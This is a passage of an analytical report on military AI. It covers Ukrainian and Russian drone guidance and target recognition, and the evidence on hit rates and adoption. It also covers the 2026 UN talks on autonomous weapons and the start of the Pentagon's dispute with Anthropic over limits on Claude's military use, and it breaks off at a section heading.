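The United States could give up germ weapons in 1969 because its nuclear arsenal would still deter an attack. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and since February 2022 it has been fighting a full-scale invasion by Russia, which has far more soldiers, so it has as strong a reason as any state to use whatever works. Both countries use AI to analyse intelligence, plan strikes, recognise targets and steer drones, and both are trying to get more of it to the front.

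### From the camera to the map

Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, takes in tens of terabytes of video, photographs, sound and text every day. Commanders see the results as enemy positions on a digital map, which they can open on a phone or tablet. The fullest public account of the AI behind it is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers. Some of what it describes has since changed.

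In 2022, a volunteer group called Avengers, later part of the Delta project, began training software to recognise Russian vehicles passing fixed cameras along main roads. The software lost most of its use when Russian forces left northern Ukraine and their columns no longer passed the cameras. The team turned to drone footage, in which the same tank can appear from any height or angle. People had to label huge numbers of images by hand, following common rules. The team also built a test set that showed, for example, a tank in different colours, hidden in bushes or under a net. It found that several small models, each trained on one kind of drone or satellite image, were more accurate than one large model for all images.

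Live drone video goes through a streaming service called VEZHA. Software ranks the streams by how much is happening, so that analysts can focus on the active ones. When CSIS wrote, people still did most of the identifying and logging of vehicles. After a flight, the software also searches footage that is too blurred or shot from too high for people to make out. It isn't used on all footage because that would take too much computing.

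Other programs handle sound and text. Zvook, a network of listening posts that cost about $500 each, recognises drones and missiles by their noise and usually puts them on the Delta map within 12 seconds. Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and picks out names, places and equipment. Its founder estimates that it cuts the human labour by 99%.

Target recognition runs the same image software on the drone itself. The program scans the camera's picture, labels a shape as a truck, a tank or a person, and follows it from frame to frame. CSIS reports that the usual range in combat grew from 300 metres to about a kilometre. A soldier quoted by Radio Svoboda (2026) said the AI detects a target a kilometre away and draws a box around it even when the pilot cannot see it. Decoys, camouflage and fog still cause mistakes, and developers retrain the models often. In UNN's *Without GPS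 and constant communication*, the Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the software compares the camera's picture with stored examples and does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

### Why decisions moved on board

The most common strike drone in this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from its camera. It needs a radio link, which a jammer breaks by flooding the frequency with noise. Russian units surround valuable vehicles and positions with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control as the drone nears its target, when aim matters most. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones too, and a hill or a building can block the signal as a drone descends.

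Even a good link has a delay, which CSIS estimates at two to three seconds. A truck driving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards where the truck was.

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one a person has chosen. It deals with both problems because the pilot picks the target from outside the jammer's reach, and the drone needs no signal after that. TFL-1, a system made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde. Portable jammers don't usually reach that far.

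The shortage of soldiers is another reason to automate drones. Flying an FPV drone by hand is difficult, and stress and tiredness make it harder. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

Cheap chips made this affordable. The Fourth Law's module is a camera and a small computer board that cost $50 to $100, and developers build much of their software from free, open-source programs. Civilian companies were already using the basic method of tracking an object years earlier. In 2014, Skydio, an American drone maker, developed software that let a consumer drone follow an athlete. The war provided buyers, training images and a reason to hurry.

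Jamming has also led to a solution that needs no AI. A fibre-optic drone sends its signals through a thin cable that it unrolls behind it, so they can't be jammed and the pilot keeps control until impact. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The Guard is only one part of the Ukrainian forces, but the figure suggests that jamming does not inevitably lead to onboard AI.

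A foreign supplier, like an enemy, can cut a drone's communications link. In November 2026, new limits on Starshield, a satellite service run by the American company SpaceX, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission using the service had reportedly failed (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). A drone that can finish its task on its own is less exposed to such decisions.

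### One attack, step by step

Suppose a Ukrainian crew attacks a moving supply truck. The table draws on CSIS's accounts of VEZHA, TFL-1 and VGI-9, another widely used guidance system, and on UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*, which describes a newer module.

| Stage | What people do | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A reconnaissance crew films a road, and an analyst identifies the truck and logs it | Moves the busy video stream up the analysts' queue and puts the position on the Delta map |
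| Decision | A commander gives the target to a drone crew | Shows the crew the same map |
| Flight | The pilot enters a PIN to unlock the guidance, then flies the drone by hand | Displays the strength of the radio link |
| Jamming on the way | The pilot levels off and switches on cruise mode | Holds height, speed and direction until the drone is through |
| Search | The pilot finds the truck and confirms that it is the target | In newer modules, draws a box around anything that looks like a target |
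| Lock | The pilot flips a switch | Outlines the truck and takes over the flying |
| Final approach | The pilot can nudge the aim if the link survives, and otherwise can only wait | One program tracks the truck while another flies the drone into it |

A person chooses the truck, and the software guides the drone to it. The drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Its aim is also imprecise. Operators told CSIS to expect a hit within a "reasonable" distance of the point they picked, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

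A drone that can already recognise trucks and steer into them needs only different software to become an autonomous weapon, which does both without an operator's approval. Drones like this may have carried out one attack. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* repeats a claim by the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that in 2024 ten quadcopters flew to Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to an operator, programmed to attack whatever they detected. He said crews who later inspected the area found that the drones had hit two soldiers and a truck. His statements, first made to New Scientist, are the only evidence for the attack.

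The Ukrainian defence ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target, according to UNITED24 Media, a state-backed outlet. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons, so the rules may be easy to change. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the idea of a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument", because the operator is under constant pressure to defer to a faster machine.

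Automation has gone further in air defence than in ground attack. In June 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that an interceptor had destroyed a Russian Shahed attack drone over Kharkiv region with 95% of the process from launch to impact automated. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes the remaining human role as a single click. One successful trial is weak evidence of reliability, and the percentage depends on how one divides the process into steps. Still, a mistake over open country is less likely to kill the wrong person when the target is a drone.

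### How far to trust the hit rates

Front-line operators told CSIS that small FPV drones usually succeed in 10 to 15% of missions, and that very good pilots manage 30 to 50%. CSIS estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. It describes this as a three- to fourfold gain, though its ranges imply a gain of 3.5 to 8 times. These numbers come from interviews, some of them with people who sell the equipment, and nobody tested guided and unguided drones against the same targets.

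Two manufacturers, The Fourth Law and the drone maker Vyriy, more modestly claim two to four times as many hits for about 10% more money, but Defence Matters points out that no independent test data have appeared. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that The Fourth Law's module hit with all of its first ten launches. Ten launches are too few to establish much, because a system with a true hit rate of 75% would still hit with all ten launches about one time in eighteen.

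In September 2026, the defence ministry and Brave1, the state's defence technology agency, held the first common test, inviting seven companies to attack a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres away and hit the vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven passed and were recommended for purchase, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. This is better evidence than a company's brochure because everyone faced the same task. But each team had at most three attempts and needed two hits, so a module that hits half the time would pass half the time. The ministry's description also does not mention jamming, the main reason for having the modules.

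Commanders need only a rough estimate of hit rates to decide whether a drone guidance module is worth buying. If a drone costs *c* and hits with probability *p*, each hit costs *c*/*p* on average. Suppose guidance adds 10% to the price. If it doubles the hit rate, the cost per hit falls to 55% of what it was, and if it quadruples the rate, to about 28%. DroneXL (2026) did a similar calculation with the makers' numbers and got savings of 40 to 70%. Guidance lowers the cost per hit if it raises the hit rate by more than 10%, so a buyer could disbelieve most of the makers' claims and still be right to order the module.

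Complete drones vary more in price than modules do. Vyriy offered a ten-inch FPV drone with TFL-1 for 18,500 hryvnias, roughly $450. A night version from The Fourth Law with a thermal camera costs 48,000 hryvnias, a little over $1,000, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*.

### How many drones carry it

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds, so the AI share was about 0.5%. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion delivered 33,000 AI guidance kits, according to CNews (2026), a Russian technology outlet. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) reported that Ukraine expected to receive 3 million FPV drones that year. Auterion's kits alone would have equipped about 1% of them, and the real share was higher because other companies also supplied modules.

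The ministry says that successful strikes using AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September 2026, but it gave no starting figure. If such strikes were 1% of the total in January, they would be around 10% by September, and if they were 5%, around half. *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reported in June that pilots still flew most drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI on short-range drones to 2025 and says larger drones with AI targeting began hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front in the spring of 2026.

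CNews also repeats an estimate, which it attributes to Fedorov, that drones with AI elements accounted for up to 90% of hits on enemy targets by August 2025. That is very hard to reconcile with the other figures, and he may have been speaking of drones in general.

The ministry counted 819,737 drone strikes in 2025, according to Army Technology (2026). Dividing that by the 3 million FPV drones delivered gives about 27%. This is only a rough hit rate, because the count includes strikes by other types of drone, some of which can drop bombs many times, and not every delivered drone flew. Still, it is much closer to what operators told CSIS about ordinary drones than to the 70 to 80% for guided ones, as one would expect if few drones had guidance.

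### Russian systems

Russia faces the same problem with jamming and has found similar solutions. Less is publicly known about its systems, and most of what is known comes from Ukraine or its allies. Kryzhanivska, citing research by the Ukrainian organisations AIN and Molfar, reports that Russia began developing autonomous guidance in 2023. Some Russian drones and cruise missiles can now navigate without satellites. Some designs can also find, select and strike a target without an operator, which would make them autonomous weapons. On 2 December 2026, Russian forces attacked Kyiv with drones that used an autonomous guidance system.

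In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), Rob Lee, an analyst at the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, says Russia uses AI-equipped Molniya drones against the city of Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv. He adds that the recognition software still makes many errors. Over a city, such errors can kill people far from any military target. Russia plans to build more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and put AI into them.

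Both sides seem to be using the war to improve their software. Russia has recently flown dozens of jet-powered drones in daylight, when they are easier to shoot down. Analysts cited by Kryzhanivska think one purpose is to train and calibrate autonomous systems. A senior Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters in April that Russia was also increasingly using AI to plan its drone and missile attacks, which could greatly shorten the preparation for each attack.

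UA.News reported that Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 Molniya and Lancet drones in the week to 4 November 2026 and said its forces had stopped 7,225 of them, or 91%. The count does not separate drones with AI from the rest, and an army has reasons to report success. But if the true share is close to nine in ten, Russia has a strong incentive to build drones that are harder to stop.

Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. According to CSIS, the drones' computers work out their location by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. When CSIS described this system, an operator still largely flew the last part of the Lyutyi drone's route by hand. The Lyutyi is reportedly responsible for most successful strikes on Russian oil refineries.

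### How Ukraine speeds development

In 2022, Ukraine had seven companies making about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, it had more than 500, making 4.5 million FPV drones. The army expected to receive only 3 million. For 2026, Ukraine allocated around 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones, an average of about 3,300 euros each. In October, the defence ministry said its purchasing agency had contracted for 300% more drones than in 2025 (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026).

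Ukrainian army units can choose equipment themselves on Brave1 Market, a state website. They receive reward points, called E-points, for hits on the enemy and spend them on the site. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) counted 46 AI products there, including modules for target recognition and automatic guidance. More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make AI drones. If a module fails at the front, the soldiers who tried it can order from another maker next time, without waiting for an official to rewrite a contract.

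In 2025 the ministry's purchasing agency delivered 2.4 million FPV drones, still mainly through direct contracts with manufacturers. DOT-Chain Defence, an online ordering system for units, accounted for 200,000 drones. The points also give units a reason to claim as many hits as they can, and the ministry's total of nearly 820,000 strikes depends on its own confirmation of those claims.

Approval is also fast. The ministry cleared 1,526 new types of weapons and equipment for supply in the first eight months of 2026, nine-tenths of them made in Ukraine, according to UA.News' *Ukraina może w tym roku wyprodukować do 9 milionów dronów FPV* (2026). The interceptor that shot down the Shahed in June went from prototype to combat in less than a year.

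Foreign companies come to Ukraine to learn what works. Skydio's older drone failed badly under Russian jamming, so the company's staff made over 30 visits between 2022 and 2024 and developed a new drone that resists jamming and navigates without GPS. The American firm Shield AI had to fly its reconnaissance aircraft past seven jammers on a test range before Ukrainian forces flew it over the front. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt runs another supplier, Perennial Autonomy. For Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, Ukraine has become the largest testing ground for military AI, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

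In March 2026 Ukraine began offering allies its battlefield data for training AI. Fedorov said the collection, which Ukraine keeps updating, contains millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. The Insider reported that partners can train models on a special platform without seeing the secret data. Ukraine had already given approved domestic companies similar access. A drone maker could ask for footage from a particular height and type of camera and train its software inside the ministry's system.

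Labelled combat footage is hard to get in peacetime, and foreign armies and companies had wanted Ukraine's collection for years. Sharing it helps Ukraine, because allies may develop better weapons for the country sooner. It also spreads what Ukraine has learned to countries that are not at war, and they would keep that knowledge even if a later agreement limited such weapons.

### What survival explains

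Ukraine's case strongly supports the claim that a state fighting for its survival adopts what works. Ukraine went from a token order of guided drones in 2024 to large-scale use in 2025, and its stated goal is to put machine vision and AI on every drone at the front, according to ForUA (2026). A Ukrainian government would be unlikely to accept a ban on terminal guidance while Russian jammers were operating. Russia has adopted much the same technology though it is not fighting to survive as a state, which suggests that a threat to the state's existence is not necessary and that an adapting enemy may be enough.

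Despite the need, the armed forces did not get all the technology they wanted. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that in November 2025 Ukraine's deputy defence minister said fully automated interceptors did not exist yet, though Ukraine had "partly implemented" the idea in some devices. Drones that coordinate with one another have been harder to build than expected, although Euromaidan Press counts more than a hundred missions with software that lets several drones decide which strikes first.

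Ukraine has also limited the use of AI by keeping its rule that a person decides on each strike. The rule has held up under great pressure, but so far it has probably put Ukraine at little military disadvantage. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might go wrong and endanger Ukrainian troops or civilians, so commanders have practical reasons to want an operator. The rule will be harder to keep if the software becomes clearly better than the operator. No treaty on this issue binds either side yet, though states are discussing one at the United Nations.

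### Small models and frontier models

None of this required the most capable AI. The model in a guidance module is small enough to run on an inexpensive circuit board, and it differs from frontier AI in kind as well as scale.

| | Drone guidance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognise and follow certain objects in a video | Handle almost any task involving text, code or images |
| Where it runs | On a cheap board inside the drone | In large data centres |
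| Training data | Thousands to millions of labelled images, often from one type of camera | Enormous collections of text, code and images |
| Who builds it | Many small companies, often starting from free software | A few very large companies and well-funded laboratories |
| Effect of a halt to large training runs | Almost none | New models stop or come later |

A pause on frontier AI would probably apply to training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. A company could train a model to recognize trucks with far less than any proposed threshold. Ukraine and Russia could therefore keep improving their drones during a pause, and their armies would have little reason to oppose one for the sake of their drones. Similarly, a treaty banning autonomous weapons would not restrict the largest training runs.

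A pause on new large models might still slow drone software a little, because engineers can use such models to write code or label images. But existing models would remain available for that work, and the Avengers team's experience suggests that good labelled footage matters more than model size.

### Where larger models might matter

Larger models are more likely to be useful at headquarters, where the work involves reading reports and weighing options. Ukraine uses AI in its command systems and to help plan operations. Palantir's software combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports, and its Gotham product looks for links between events, objects and people. Griselda does similar work on intercepted speech. Public accounts rarely name the models in these systems, so it is hard to tell how much the systems depend on frontier AI. The clearest reported case of military use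 of a frontier model is American use of Anthropic's Claude.

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre that the Ukrainian defence ministry founded in March 2026, wants to go much further. He told Hunder that separate systems would eventually merge into one network that recommends decisions at every level, from front-line units to the high command. If the fighting continues, he expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years, in which the side with more data and a better understanding of it would have the advantage.

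If he is right, general reasoning ability could become directly valuable in war, and a government would hesitate to slow it. But this is a forecast by an official whose job is to promote such systems. Even with better planning, an army is still limited by its supply of shells and the number of soldiers available to hold a trench. There is no public evidence yet that an army with a newer large model fights better than one with last year's.

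People who doubt that governments will slow AI can also argue, without relying on Tsvok's forecast, that success on the battlefield makes armies want AI of every kind, whatever the technical differences. A minister who has seen guided drones destroy convoys may not ask whether a proposed restriction covers small models or large ones. There are signs of this demand abroad. On 1 July 2026, Ukraine issued its first permit to export finished combat drones to the US military, and the Pentagon has since placed an additional order for 1,320 FPV drones with one Ukrainian company.

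But those orders are for drones, and 1,320 of them would last Ukraine little more than an hour at its planned rate for the year. They do little to pay for data centres, whose owners rely on civilian customers and investors. The political effect could be larger than the financial one. Companies that want to avoid regulation can point to Ukraine and argue that any limit on AI would weaken the army, and legislators may believe them even where they are wrong. A government that wanted to slow frontier AI could respond by explicitly exempting small battlefield models, which would do little to undermine the purpose of the pause.

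## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Ukraine requires a person to decide on each strike, but this is a national rule that its government could drop at any time. Since 2013, governments have discussed whether international law should require something similar. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none covers autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

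### From the first meetings to an agreed text

The talks began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal expert group followed. Kommersant reported that only 26 of the 88 participants at a 2018 session wanted a complete ban. Russia, the United States, Japan and Israel were among those that did not. Russia would have accepted a French and German proposal for a political declaration on the human role, but that proposal also failed.

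By the review conference of December 2021, a majority of the convention's 125 members wanted limits on autonomous weapons, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren't science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding limits. The American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text clarifying what existing law requires.

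In November 2023 the members gave the experts up to three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). "Instrument" can mean a treaty or a text with no legal force, so governments that opposed a treaty could help draft its possible contents without agreeing to have one. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

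### What the rules would cover

Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They start from international humanitarian law, which already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2026), a draft from December 2025, would bar states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that could not be used in compliance with that law. States could keep only the few they needed for training and for developing countermeasures. It also called for human judgement and control suited to the circumstances.

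The September text is weaker. Delegates discussed it a week later at a preparatory meeting, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic, unofficial transcript. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, requires control and human judgement, and keeps people accountable for what the weapon does. Italy noted that people may exercise the control "directly or indirectly", which could allow many kinds of control. Brazil complained that the negotiators had diluted the prohibitions and cut every reference to reliability, predictability and traceability. Austria said a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Ireland regretted losing the requirement for a new legal review after a system is modified, a serious gap for weapons whose behaviour can change with a software update.

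The International Committee of the Red Cross wants much stricter rules. ICRC (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that are designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Under these rules Ukraine could probably keep an interceptor that destroys Shahed drones by itself, but the quadcopters that reportedly attacked Russian soldiers near Bakhmut without an operator would be illegal.

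These proposals would mainly limit the use of autonomous weapons. The 2025 draft would also have stopped states from making certain weapons, but even the Red Cross's version would not slow frontier AI. India said any rules should not impede legitimate research and development.

### The conference of November 2026

The convention now has 128 members, which decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. On 16 November, the first day of the review conference in Geneva, Russia demanded that observers, who include the Red Cross and campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, but the conference could not adopt its agenda and adjourned, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia had used a similar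 dispute two years earlier to force the annual meeting into informal session.

An Irish-led group of 50 states had asked for a strict timetable. Under its plan, experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol the same year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, Anews reports. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the participants settled on "develop" instead (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The Associated Press gives the word as "elaborate".

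The conference left open whether there will be a treaty. The new mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one, because the experts now have to produce the instrument itself, not just its elements. But the same 128 governments must agree again in 2028, and any of them can still refuse. The Red Cross regretted that the governments had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate for a legally binding instrument".

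### Who wanted binding rules and who did not

Counts of supporters vary because they measure support for different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. These included 66 members of the convention, just over half of its membership. Around 100 countries supported binding rules in November, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations, according to the Red Cross.

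Some supporters of negotiations have large armies or arms industries. The 44 states behind a call to negotiate in *Working paper* (2025), by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, include France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan.

Most of the positions below come from the September transcript. The American plan for guidelines comes from IBTimes UK, and Turkey's position comes from a United Nations transcript of the expert group's last session. The information on Ukraine comes from The Guardian, as cited by LB.ua.

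| Government | Position in 2026 | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against new restrictions, and for keeping the expert group as a forum for discussion | Existing law is enough, states should choose their own forms of human control, and these weapons can reduce the harm of war |
| United States | Against binding rules, and for non-binding guidelines written over five years | Experts need more time to work out how existing law applies |
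| Israel | Against binding rules | In September it said only that the experts' text did not settle what form an instrument should take |
| India | For more discussion | Countries face different security situations, and rules should not stigmatise new technology |
| Turkey | Against treating the experts' text as a step towards a treaty | The text should only record common ground |
| Singapore | Open to binding rules, but not yet | A treaty would achieve little without the states that build these weapons |
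| China | For further rules and a mandate acceptable to everyone | It did not say whether the rules should be binding |
| Ukraine | Supported a protocol or would accept one | None reported |

China's statement in September was so brief that it was consistent with almost any outcome. In 2018 its diplomats had said they would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. They also defined such weapons so narrowly that few real systems would have qualified.

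Ukraine's position is more surprising, since Ukraine has a stronger reason than most countries to want these weapons. The only evidence for that position is one newspaper's account. It may have seemed an easy promise to make, given the rule Ukraine already had. A protocol that also bound Russia might even help Ukraine.

News reports disagree about who did most to weaken the outcome. Reuters attributes the weakening to Russia's opposition, though it also lists the United States and Israel as opponents. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), describes complaints of obstruction "largely by Russia". Euronews, as cited in UNN's *The United States, Russia and Israel blocked restrictions on “killer robots”*, holds all three countries responsible. In the passages Anews quotes, the Red Cross criticised the result without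 naming a country.

These accounts are compatible if one separates aims from tactics. All three governments opposed binding rules, but Russia was much more willing to hold up the whole meeting. In September the American delegate praised the experts' text and asked for more meetings, while the Russian delegate said he saw no convincing argument for any new restriction. Still, even if Russia had dropped its objection, there would have been no treaty mandate while the United States opposed one.

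### Military interest or the consensus rule

Many campaigners blame the talks' consensus rule. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" it to prevent progress. The rule does explain why about 100 countries could not get a mandate that most members wanted. In the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 164 states supported the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

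But a resolution is not binding, and a majority cannot impose a treaty on a state that refuses to join it. If the convention's members had decided by vote, they might now be negotiating a protocol that Russia, the United States and Israel would not join, and Singapore's objection would then apply.

Governments adopted the protocol on blinding lasers under the same convention as these talks and by the same consensus rule, so the rule did not prevent a limit on a weapon that no major power badly wanted. Several powerful states now want to keep the option of having autonomous weapons. Military interest therefore better explains why those states face no limits, while the consensus rule better explains why the others still have no treaty among themselves.

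Even that explanation is incomplete, because the willing states could write a treaty elsewhere but have so far mostly preferred to stay in the convention. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September that moving them outside the convention would deepen divisions, and South Korea stressed the need to keep all major states involved.

### The landmine treaty

Supporters of leaving the convention point to anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them. In 1996 the convention's members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a complete ban outside the convention. They finished within about a year, and 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. It prohibits making, keeping, transferring and using the mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

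In 2021 the German magazine Stern judged that this approach, in which willing states agree first and then pressure the rest, had largely worked for mines (*Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*). Members of the mine ban treaty destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and the open trade in them nearly stopped. Many states outside the treaty also used fewer mines for years, perhaps because it had stigmatized the weapon. But Russia laid mines on a huge scale after invading Ukraine in 2022, and the treaty gave its members no power to stop it.

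Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. All five border Russian territory, and all had left by February 2026. Ukraine declared in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which does not let a country at war withdraw until the fighting ends.

The mine ban lasted more than twenty years in countries that felt safe enough without mines, and broke down first where a strong neighbour had become dangerous, as Jervis's comparison of Britain and Austria would suggest. A treaty on autonomous weapons among willing states might follow the same pattern, since the European states nearest to Russia would have the most to fear from obeying it if Russia did not. It could still restrain many other countries and make the weapons harder to buy.

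### What American and Chinese leaders have agreed

The United States and China have reached a narrower understanding outside the UN talks. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The understanding covers only that decision, and there is no public sign that either country wanted to hand it to a machine.

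The understanding of November 2026 is broader and less certain. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement.

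Bessent did not say what makes an operation "major" or what a person has to do to be "involved". A commander who orders a thousand drones into an area is involved, even if the drones then choose every target. On that reading, the two leaders' understanding would permit the weapons under discussion in Geneva. It also leaves both countries free to develop more capable AI, and Bessent said it would not affect their competition. The understanding is separate from the two governments' wider AI dialogue.

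### Checking a rule about software

It is much harder to prove that a drone chose its own target than to prove that an army used mines, since a deminer can dig up a mine and show it to a journalist. A drone that chooses its own targets may differ from a human-controlled one only in its software, and an inspection would reveal little about the software the drone runs a few days later. Armies could keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each strike, but they would have to show outsiders the records, which would reveal how they fight.

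A country could also break an agreement quickly. Battleships took years to build, but a country that had kept its drones under human control might need only a software update to make them autonomous. A rule against stockpiling autonomous weapons would not help much if ordinary drones could be converted overnight. Rules on use would still matter to armies that train their soldiers to follow the law, and investigators could sometimes find out afterwards what had happened.

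The talks have produced no binding limit in thirteen years, so any delay they have caused must have come from governments' fear of criticism. That fear may be part of why Ukraine has kept human operators for its drones, though its commanders also worry about drones attacking the wrong people. Technical difficulty has probably held autonomous weapons back more than diplomacy has.

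## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude

Anthropic, an American AI company, would not let the US military use its general-purpose model Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, rejected these limits in a contract with the company, declared it a "supply-chain risk" and stopped using Claude. Months later, in Geneva, the United States also opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, which would have restricted it much more than Anthropic's terms.

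### The contract and the two excluded uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, one of four frontier AI contracts it awarded that year. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks.

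The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin lists the facts neither side disputed. The Pentagon had looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or conduct offensive cyber operations. But its terms had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These two limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

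In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael kept trading drafts by email until early March.

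### The question about Venezuela

In January American forces captured the Venezuelan leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive, talking to a company that supplied software to the Pentagon, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave the court press articles identifying the operation as Maduro's capture.

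Michael took the remark as a sign of hostility because he thought the contract clearly permitted that use. Anthropic denied having any objection, and the government did not dispute that Amodei had said so before it acted against the company. Lin pointed out that nothing in the record showed whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael also did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. Still, an officer who heard that a supplier was asking such questions could reasonably wonder whether it would object next time.

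### The measures of February and March

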